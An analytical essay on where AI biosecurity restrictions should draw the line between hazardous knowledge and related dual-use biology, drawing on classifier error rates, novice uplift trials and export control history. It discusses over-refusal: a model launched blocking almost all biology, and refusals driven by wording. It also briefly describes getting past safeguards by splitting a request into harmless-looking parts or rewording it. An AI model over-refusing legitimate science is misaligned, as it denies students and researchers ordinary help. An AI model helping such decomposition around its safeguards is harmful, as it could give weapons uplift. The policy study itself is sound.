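# How far AI models' restrictions on dangerous topics should extend to related knowledge

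## Dangerous knowledge and the knowledge around it

AI developers restrict what their models will say about a few subjects that could help someone kill people in large numbers. Biological weapons are the standard example. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that every safety framework the leading AI companies had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two reasons for this priority. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheap DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily bought laboratory machines have reduced the material obstacles that used to protect people.

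Most of the science involved is ordinary, though. Students learn it, vaccine makers depend on it and hospital laboratories apply it every day. A developer that wants to keep a model from helping with weapons must therefore decide how much of the surrounding biology to restrict. If the restriction is too narrow, users may get dangerous help through neighbouring subjects, but if it is too wide, the model won't help the students, doctors and researchers who make up nearly all of the people asking.

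### How a model comes to know biology

A language model learns by predicting text. As it works through an enormous body of writing, the training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Some of the scientific papers, books and online discussions in the training data cover virology, so, as Anthropic explains, the model picks it up along with everything else.

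A developer can restrict a model at three points. It can leave texts out of the training data. It can change the trained model, either by teaching it to decline certain requests or by trying to remove the knowledge altogether. Or it can screen questions and answers during use with a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels them as restricted or allowed. When the classifier labels one as restricted, the developer can refuse the request or use a fallback, which passes the question to a less capable model.

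*Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists training for harmlessness, refusal, and the monitoring of inputs and outputs as the general safeguards. Companies usually combine several. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and explains that the failure of one safeguard then does less damage. The three points also differ in how much information is available. Someone who filters training data has only a text and its subject and can't know who will later ask about it, while a classifier at the moment of use has at least the question and the conversation around it.

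### Core, margin and error

The hazardous core is the small body of knowledge that would directly help someone cause mass harm and that nearly everyone agrees should be restricted. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, describes it as a "tiny fraction" of biology. Related knowledge shares steps, methods or vocabulary with the core but has ordinary uses. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

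No classifier finds the edge of the core exactly, so a developer may deliberately block a band of probably harmless content, called the safety margin, to miss less of the core. Over-blocking happens when a model restricts too much and refuses legitimate requests or answers them less well. If it restricts too little, users can get dangerous help through unrestricted subjects, which is called leakage.

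How much a restriction achieves depends on uplift, which is how much using a model raises a person's chance of success compared with what is available without it. Related knowledge can give uplift even though much of it is in libraries, because a model, unlike a website, can answer follow-up questions when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had an unrestricted Claude. Biodefence experts gave the second group's plans much higher marks.

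Plans on paper are a weak stand-in for laboratory work, however, and Anthropic's laboratory pilot, in which eight people did basic tasks, found no evidence of uplift. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial of mid-2025 models in which novices doing virology-related laboratory work gained no statistically significant advantage overall. Models have improved a good deal since then, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

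Any classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless question that it blocks, and a false negative is a core question that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked questions that belong to the core, and recall is the share of core questions that the classifier blocks. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions about biology, and 100 of them belong to the core. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

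| Boundary | Core questions blocked | Core questions missed | Harmless questions blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Middling | 85 | 15 | 765 | 10% | 85% |
| Wide | 99 | 1 | 19,701 | 0.5% | 99% |

Moving from the narrow boundary to the middle one stops 25 more core questions and blocks 725 more harmless ones, or 29 for each core question stopped. Moving from the middle boundary to the wide one stops only 14 more core questions and blocks roughly 1,350 more harmless ones for each. These ratios are high mainly because core questions are rare. The middle classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a hundred harmless questions, yet nine out of ten of the questions it blocks are harmless. Accuracy is a poor guide because a classifier that blocked nothing would label 99.9% of the questions correctly.

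Recall is also an incomplete measure, because it counts only questions that belong to the core. If a user pieces together dangerous help from questions outside the core, none of those questions counts as a false negative, so a classifier with perfect recall can still let dangerous help through.

### Three ways of being related

Calling a subject "related" to the core can mean quite different things, and they call for different treatment.

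Some knowledge covers a step that anyone carrying out the dangerous task must perform. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines. To make one, scientists must grow the pathogen it is supposed to protect against, and someone who wanted that pathogen as a weapon would have to grow it too. No restriction on the subject can separate these two people, however carefully it is worded, because at this stage they are doing the same work and differ only in who they are and what they intend. The sensible response is to withhold the practical detail from anonymous users and release it to people whose identity and work somebody has checked.

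Other knowledge shares a method with the dangerous task without being a step in it. Anthropic's second example, the blood pressure drug captopril, fits better here. The venom of the Brazilian pit viper contains peptides, short chains of amino acids, that make blood pressure drop sharply. *Animal Venoms Targeting Cellular Mechanisms* recounts that researchers got the idea for the drug after finding that these peptides inhibit an enzyme that helps keep blood pressure up. Captopril itself contains no venom. *Therapeutic Potential of Peptides Derived from Animal Venoms* describes it as a synthetic drug that chemists developed after studying the structure of a venom peptide. It reached patients in 1981 as the first approved human drug based on an animal toxin, according to *From Animal Poisons and Venoms to Medicines*.

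Making captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from research on snake venom, brings nobody closer to a weapon, but the skills of isolating a toxin and learning how it acts on the body would also serve someone with bad intentions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out similar overlaps: methods for making vaccines can also produce harmful viruses, and tools for creating treatments also work on dangerous toxins. Because the harm from a shared method depends on the target, a developer can leave the method open and restrict only its application to a short list of dangerous agents. The objection is that a user might learn the method on a harmless target and then apply it to a dangerous one without the model's help. How serious this is depends on how much difficult work remains after the switch, which varies by method.

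Other knowledge shares only vocabulary with the core. A historian of arms treaties, a nurse reading about anthrax vaccination and a pupil who has to define "virulence" all use alarming words, but blocking them prevents no harm. The right response is a better classifier. Current safeguards often fail to distinguish such requests from dangerous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that, in a test of AI agents on biological research tasks, refusals followed the wording of a request instead of the underlying biology. Harmless work that contains flagged words gets refused, and hazardous work can pass if its wording does not reveal the hazard. Widening a vocabulary-based restriction would therefore not necessarily catch the hazards it misses.

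### A ladder of questions about influenza

Knowledge about influenza goes from harmless to dangerous gradually. The subjects below range from school biology to research that few people would want a public model to assist. The last column applies the recommendations of BioTIER, which sorts questions into those a model should answer for everyone, only for verified researchers, or for nobody.

| Subject | Boundaries that block it | BioTIER's recommendation |
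|---|---|---|
| What a flu virus is and how it reproduces | None | Answer everyone |
| Why flu strains change from year to year | Wide | Answer everyone |
| How flu vaccines work and, in outline, how factories make them | Wide | Answer everyone |
| Surveillance and the modelling of outbreaks | Wide | Answer everyone |
| Laboratory methods for rebuilding or altering flu viruses; the 1918 pandemic strain | Wide, middling | Verified researchers only |
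| What makes a high-risk strain more transmissible | Wide, middling, narrow | Refuse everyone |

The narrow boundary inconveniences almost nobody, but it leaves all the laboratory skills of virology open to anonymous users. The middle boundary takes a tool away from working flu researchers unless the developer makes an exception for them. The wide boundary also shuts out epidemiologists and vaccine makers, and mostly adds safety margin in return. Developers have gone wider still. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which would include the most basic ones.

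Vaccine production is hard to place on the ladder because questions about it vary in practical detail. A general account of how a factory makes flu vaccine belongs with school biology, but a production engineer's question about why a virus stock will not grow concerns a component and belongs near the top. Questions about the same virus can also need different restrictions. Marshall and colleagues wrote eight test questions about avian influenza as a government-regulated pathogen, and placed six in the set for verified researchers and two in the set that models should refuse to everyone. The standard measure of how many people each case infects appears at both ends of their scheme, under epidemiology, which they would leave open, and under the assessment of pandemic potential, which they would close.

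### Export control as a comparison

Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. Export control laws govern which goods, software and technical information may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Exporters find an item's number on the list and check it against a chart of countries to learn whether the sale needs a licence. BIS explains that even unlisted goods can need a licence because of who will receive them or how they will be used. Information also counts as an item. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a spoken or written exchange with a foreign person is enough to release controlled technology, so a conversation can need a licence.

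Export control is a useful comparison because it also tries to restrict knowledge that has ordinary uses, and regulators have spent decades deciding where to stop. BIS's *Part 734*, for example, leaves published information, the results of fundamental research and the teaching of regular university courses outside the rules. AI developers cannot simply copy this exemption, because much of what a model learns from is published text, and the worry is that the model will gather, explain and apply it.

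Export law also draws the line between influenza viruses in a different place. FIU's *ECCN Details* reproduces the 2020 text of the American entry for human and animal pathogens, which covers the reconstructed 1918 virus and highly pathogenic avian influenza but not seasonal flu. The entry defines the avian strains by a laboratory measure of how deadly they are to chickens. University guides show that both viruses are still on the list, with MIT (2026) including the avian strains and the University of Alabama's *Export-Controlled Biological Materials and Chemicals* the 1918 virus. Vaccines have their own entry. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1995) records the creation of a category to authorise exports of vaccines that contain listed microorganisms. The regulators thus had their own live-vaccine problem, and they solved it by naming the beneficial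 product and treating it separately. They could do so because a vial of vaccine is a distinct object, whereas a question about growing a virus carries no label that sets beneficial uses apart.

In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sued, arguing that the European rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court disagreed in 2013. It held that the work had "a practical goal" and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their research is basic. Fouchier observed that the European list did not name H7N9, a newer bird flu that had by then killed 43 people in China, and concluded that the ruling did not apply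 to it. An appeal court annulled the ruling in July 2015, but only on the procedural ground that Fouchier already had the licence, which left the main question open.

Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, about the case. He thinks dual use depends on circumstances as well as on the pathogen. In his view, the H5N1 work was no problem in a safe laboratory in Rotterdam but would have been extremely problematic in Damascus.

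A licensing officer can act on that difference, and this is where the comparison with AI models is weakest. The officer has a named applicant and a particular shipment, and BIS tells exporters to establish, among other things, what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. A model can judge the subject from the conversation, but it relies on users to say who they are, where they are and what they want the information for. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. For anonymous users, the boundary therefore has to depend mainly on subject and level of detail, even though the vaccine maker and the weapon maker may ask about the same subject in the same detail.

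## How dangerous knowledge can be reached through related subjects

If the boundary for anonymous users has to depend on subject and level of detail, the obvious choice is to draw it tightly around the hazardous core. The main argument against doing so is that harmless pieces can add up to a dangerous whole. A user who cannot get the core from a model may still get everything around it and work out the rest. This assembly argument has four premises:

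1. The pieces are available in subjects that a narrow restriction leaves open.
2. Someone who is not already an expert can recognise which pieces matter.
3. That person can assemble them into something that works.
4. A model makes the recognising or the assembling substantially easier.

All four conditions have to hold. If nobody can recognise or assemble the pieces, leaving the related subjects open does no harm, and if a model adds nothing, restricting it protects nobody. But the more easily people can do this with a library alone, the less a model can add, so old evidence that outsiders can assemble dangerous knowledge is partly evidence that restricting models would not stop them.

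Few people dispute that the component knowledge is available in biology. The science is published, and a narrow restriction still lets a model explain most laboratory methods. Developers also cannot easily remove this knowledge, because a model can use a dangerous text that the user supplies in the conversation and can sometimes infer erased facts from related ones. The other three premises are harder to judge.

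### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a project to test whether a country with modest resources could design an atomic bomb from published work. The project took its name from the "Nth country", analysts' term for the next, unknown state to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

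The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use only open literature and unclassified technical support, including the laboratory's computers. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that its members could not reveal by their expressions that the physicists were on the right track.

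The managers had planned for one year, but the work lasted until the spring of 1967 and took about three person-years. The physicists chose the harder of two known bomb types, partly because they found it more interesting, and their design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them afterwards that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

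So outsiders to weapons work could find and recognise the pieces, but these three were unusual. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime designers, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their report also mentions possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, and the government still withholds the details.

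The experiment did not involve building the device or obtaining plutonium. According to an estimate in an appendix to the report, the necessary reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million at the time and employed several hundred people. Without such an industry, knowing how to design a bomb was of little use. The National Security Archive notes that access to material such as plutonium is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Biology has no barrier quite like it, since living organisms reproduce, so more of the protection has to come from people's lack of knowledge or skill.

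When the Department of Energy later reviewed the reports for release, it withheld the bibliography, even though the physicists had consulted only unclassified works that anyone could read. The reviewers evidently thought that a list of the works that mattered was itself worth protecting, as the second premise of the assembly argument holds.

### The hydrogen bomb article and classification by compilation

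The Livermore physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Twelve years later, the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print an article that purported to explain how such a bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist and activist, had written it using public sources. The Department of Energy sued, and in March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily barred publication.

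The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies whoever the author is and even if the sources were public, and it had made the Livermore design secret as the physicists drew it up.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some dead ends, though he did not think it would let a reader build one, which takes a large industrial effort. In AI safety terms, this is a judgement about uplift. It answers the common objection that public facts cannot do further harm, because collecting and sorting them could save someone years.

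No higher court ruled on the question. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Restricting one publisher achieved little because someone else could do the same work.

A separate American rule, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standard for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. Someone who wants to restrict a subject because it could contribute to a dangerous whole should likewise be able to say what the whole contains that the parts do not.

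The order also restricts the compilation but not its parts, whereas a wide boundary withholds the parts so that nobody can combine them. Whether a developer needs to go that far depends on who combines them. If the model does, the developer can have it refuse that step and still answer questions on the surrounding subjects. There is no such step to refuse if the user combines the parts on paper or with several different models. A user can also split a dangerous request into parts that each look harmless. The case for withholding the parts is therefore strongest where the developer cannot see them being combined, and where the model supplies them much better than a library would.

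### Skills that are hard to write down

Frank doubted that facts were enough. When he introduced the Livermore results to officials, he recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He argued that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding is much harder to transfer. Scholars call this understanding tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and find difficult to put into words.

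Much of the support for this reply comes from the history of biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared past programmes and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill and organisation had been a greater obstacle than missing facts. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of staff, ample money and written procedures, but it still needed years to move production of a weapon from one facility to another, and had to send experienced people along with the documents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It turned to the nerve agent sarin for its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

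These cases are few, and all of them predate models that can answer questions as problems arise. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio also object that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner learns basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and learns to carry out a whole written procedure reliably in weeks to months, but takes years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They think the simplest routes to harm require only basic competence. Such competence is common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

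Jia and colleagues also describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is expert judgement that a specialist could write down but usually does not, and a model can provide that in conversation. The second is muscle memory, which has to come from practice. The third is shared by a group of people who are used to working together. The Soviet facilities had to move people for this reason, and it is not obvious how a chatbot would replace this shared knowledge.

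Anthropic's small laboratory pilot found no uplift. Even the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which slightly supports the view that basic skill is a weak barrier.

### Trials of novices with and without models

By early 2025, test scores suggested that models would help novices a great deal. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a novice might not know what to ask or be able to act on the answer, so researchers ran trials with people.

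Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biology. This is the trial of mid-2025 models that Marshall and colleagues cite, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. In a study for Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, and they report it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In all three studies, the comparison group had the internet but no model.

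| Trial | Models tested | Participants | Work | Finding on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of mid-2025 | 153 novices, randomly assigned | Eight weeks in a laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly the same generation | 57 novices: 47 in one condition each, 10 alternating | Computer-based problems, up to 13 hours each | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
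| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed pre-release model, reported in July 2026 | About 140 non-experts in the biology groups | Written plans | No material uplift |

Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, they worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions for reaching them. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so classifier refusals could not hide what the models could do.

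Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them. So few successes provide little evidence about whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

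The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. An analysis added after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimates that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that models did harm, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills have to be seen.

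In one task, the novices failed largely because they lacked correct information, rather than manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and then join them in the laboratory. On the original count, 56 people with access to models requested the right pieces but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the manual work was hard. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the notebooks and the conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and that the models had often given incorrect advice. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

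That percentage is probably an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways. Still, many participants had already failed to recognise what mattered before their manual skill became relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might find a larger effect.

The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks, where there is no manual work to fail at. Zhang and colleagues' main figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, while accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results, although the experts had no model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On many sets the models did better alone than when novices used them, so people may gain more as they learn to use them.

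The exception among the eight sets of problems was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The model gave no advantage there, with average scores of 58% without the model and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, much of a model's help comes from identifying which source matters, which is what the Department of Energy cut from the Livermore reports. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

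Studies of written plans have had mixed results. A RAND study with models from the summer of 2023 found no significant difference between teams with and without a model. Anthropic's planning trial, which used Claude 4 models, found a clear benefit, including substantially fewer critical failures. Gupta and colleagues then found material uplift for radiological weapons but not in biology. They counted uplift as material only if a score improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people planned with the model from the beginning and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Specialists who did not know which plans had model help judged that 19% of the model-assisted biology plans contained expert-level instruction, against 69% in chemistry. The paper does not name the model, so it is hard to tell whether biology is more difficult to plan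 for or whether this model was weaker at it than Claude.

What the model is compared with also matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, an already available Chinese model, instead of with the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial covered one pathogen and no laboratory work. This comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because releasing it adds only the risk beyond what existing models already pose. But the measured uplift of each new model can then stay small while models as a group make the work steadily easier.

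*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, compares the laboratory and computer results and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is a fair reading of the results for 2025 models, but it leaves open how far better advice can make up for inexperience in the laboratory.

### Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5

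Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give significant uplift, meaning capabilities that a malicious actor could not find anywhere else. The system card, the technical report that Anthropic published in June for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, is more hedged and treats two groups of people separately.

Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make a known kind of weapon, and it applies protections as though the model would. Its tests were consistent with the model giving specific, usable information that would save even experts substantial time.

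Anthropic concludes that the model does not replace most forms of world-class expertise for well-resourced expert teams trying to develop something new, because it is weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors. However, it could probably speed up such teams and materially raise their chances of success. One of the trials behind this assessment used five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models.

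None of this contradicts Active Site's result. Fable 5 is about a year newer than most of the models in that trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The participants also differed, because Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The evaluations in the system card, however, consist of expert judgement, exercises on paper and automated tests, so they are much stronger evidence that a model can find, select and explain the right pieces than that a beginner could then make something work.

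If hands-on skill is still the main obstacle, a model helps people who have that skill but lack specialist judgement the most. Restricting related knowledge makes the most sense as a precaution against this group, but the same group also loses the most when restrictions are broad.

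## Control lists drawn too wide

Good records show how three broad American export and security controls, on commercial satellites, encryption and dangerous pathogens, hurt people working in those fields. In each case the government feared a real danger and ended up controlling much that had little to do with it.

The United States has two main control lists. BIS keeps the civil list, which covers dual-use goods. The State Department keeps the munitions list under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The disputes over satellites and encryption were partly about which list should cover them.

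### How a list outgrows its purpose

Broad wording is the most obvious cause. In 1998 Congress ordered the government to put communications satellites and related items on the munitions list. The State Department carried out this order with *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999), which covered every spacecraft, including scientific and research satellites, except the International Space Station. It also covered specially designed parts, satellite fuel, test equipment and, "without exception", all technical data for launch support. Such general wording provides a safety margin, because drafters cannot foresee every dangerous item. The rule also included a reminder that companies might need approval to give technical help based entirely on public information.

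A list also grows when one controlled part makes a whole product controlled. The law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains that any foreign-made item containing an ITAR-controlled item becomes subject to ITAR. A French satellite with a single controlled American component therefore fell under American rules. The civil list has generally let foreign products contain a small share of American content. An AI developer would be following the ITAR rule if it blocked a whole research task because one step involved a listed virus.

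Officials who decide on export licences have an incentive to err towards refusal. If they approve an export that helps an enemy, there may be a public investigation, but if they refuse a harmless one, nobody may ever hear of it. Exporters also have reason to be cautious, because a violation can bring a heavy fine, while an abandoned sale costs them only the profit. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), a large company describes turning down a Canadian firm that wanted magnets for satellite products. The buyer said the parts were not controlled, but the seller found the rules hard to decipher and decided not to risk it, so the list deterred a sale that its text may have allowed.

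Items come off control lists slowly. An incident usually prompts an addition, but removing an item requires someone to vouch for its safety when nothing has happened to force the question. If the legislature has written the item into a statute, the agencies cannot remove it even when they agree it is harmless.

### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) traces the satellite listing to a failed launch in China. In 1996, the year the government moved commercial communications satellites to the civil list, a Chinese rocket carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708 failed. The insurers wanted an explanation before covering more launches, so engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes joined a review of the accident. No American officials took part. The Defense Department later concluded that the review had very likely led China to the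 true cause of the failure. The fear was that advice on making a launch rocket reliable would also improve China's ballistic missiles.

But the advice concerned the rocket, and the companies' satellite licences had never covered rocket data. The State Department wrote in its rule that the licence requirement for investigating launch failures "has long existed". The companies had broken a narrow rule, and Congress responded by widening the list to include the satellites. The response had some value, because the new rules also put Defense Department monitors into technical meetings, where they could catch an improper exchange, but it burdened the whole industry.

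The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) surveyed 274 companies and business units to measure that burden, and 202 replied. The State Department had denied fewer than 1% of licence applications between 2003 and 2006, but companies reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales, mainly because of delay. Agreements to give technical assistance took more than three months on average to approve. Complying with the rules cost the industry about $49 million a year, and the burden was heaviest for small suppliers. Hoffner puts the lost sales at about 1% of the industry's revenue and 17% of its foreign sales.

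Anyone who judged the controls by their refusals would have missed nearly all of this loss. A developer that measures over-blocking by counting refused questions could make the same mistake, because the count leaves out people who have stopped asking.

BIS ran a much larger survey for its 2014 assessment and received 3,780 replies. Respondents estimated lost sales of between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products under ITAR, and 257 said the controls had led foreign customers to design out American parts or avoid buying them. Among organisations that used the export control system, 28% of universities had altered their research spending because of it, compared with 9% of commercial firms. One university could no longer launch educational payloads on foreign rockets because its partners did not want to deal with ITAR. These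 figures may be too high, because the respondents had an interest in lighter rules and the survey invited them to choose from a list of adverse effects.

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market a satellite without controlled American parts, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. Buyers could launch these "ITAR-free" satellites on Chinese rockets. American officials and executives who wanted reform often cited the satellites, along with the fall in the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue from 63% in 1996 to 1998 to 41% in 2002 to 2005.

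Hoffner thinks the controls explain much less of this fall than reformers claimed. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached a record 69%, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The dates also fit the reformers' account badly. The industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites in the 1996 to 1998 figures had been ordered during an earlier period of ITAR control. The first ITAR-free satellite did not count as revenue until April 2005. Meanwhile, the dot-com crash had bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The State Department also discovered that Thales's best-selling ITAR-free model had always contained controlled parts, because several American suppliers had neglected to get licences.

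The argument about dates is strong against the revenue figures but does not work against the figures for orders. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* reports that American companies won about 80% of the world's orders for commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s, about 50% in 2000, and no more than that in the following years. Accounting delays cannot explain such a quick drop, although the crash might. The size of the decline also depends on which satellites are counted. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share had fallen by 20% since 1999 for all commercial communications satellites but by only 10% for those in geostationary orbit, a category that excludes the large Iridium and Globalstar fleets of the late 1990s.

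Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, was sure that the controls were hurting the industry but conceded that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline they had caused. The Space Review calls their role significant but does not attribute the whole decline to them. The listing probably cost American manufacturers some orders, especially from customers who wanted to launch in China. The fall of 22 percentage points in revenue share does not measure that loss. The later recovery does not rule out a loss either, since the share might have been even higher without the controls.

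Getting satellites off the list took most of a decade and a half. Bills to return them to the civil list failed in 2000 and 2001, as did a 2004 proposal to let companies send marketing information to close allies without a licence. According to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the State and Defense departments told Congress in a first report in May 2011 that commercial communications satellites could leave the munitions list, under certain conditions, without threatening national security. Their final report, Breaking Defense reported, proposed moving remote-sensing satellites as well but keeping classified and highly advanced equipment on the munitions list. Congress then changed the law, and the Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls* records that most of the new rules took effect on 10 November 2014.

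The ban on sales to China stayed in force, even for foreign products with a trivial amount of American content. Hoffner believes this made the reform politically possible, because Congress could relax the control on the subject while keeping a strict one on the customer it feared most.

### Encryption and its weakened export versions

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. The American government treated it as a munition because the spread of strong encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from American intelligence. But banks and ordinary computer users needed the same technology to protect themselves.

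As a compromise, the government allowed the export of weak encryption. Encryption relies on a secret number called a key, and a longer key is harder to find by trial or calculation. Mass-market exports were usually limited to 40 bits for the ciphers that scramble messages and 512 bits for the procedures two computers use to agree on a key. The 512-bit limit is weaker than it sounds because mathematical shortcuts make those keys easier to find. Many companies therefore supported weak export ciphers alongside strong domestic ones.

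The control also applied to people who only wanted to publish. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the computer code, for instructions in plain English and even for an academic paper of analysis and equations. The department did not say that the paper was exempt until June 1995, after he had sued.

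A federal district court found the licensing rules unconstitutional, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The judges held that source code is a form of expression and that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over it. An official could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the final decision. Oddly, a printed book of encryption code needed no licence, while the same text on a floppy disk did. The rules also denied encryption software the exceptions that other software had, such as those for published work and research.

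The government asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion to reconsider the case, but the government relaxed the rules before a larger panel could decide, so the opinion never became a lasting precedent.

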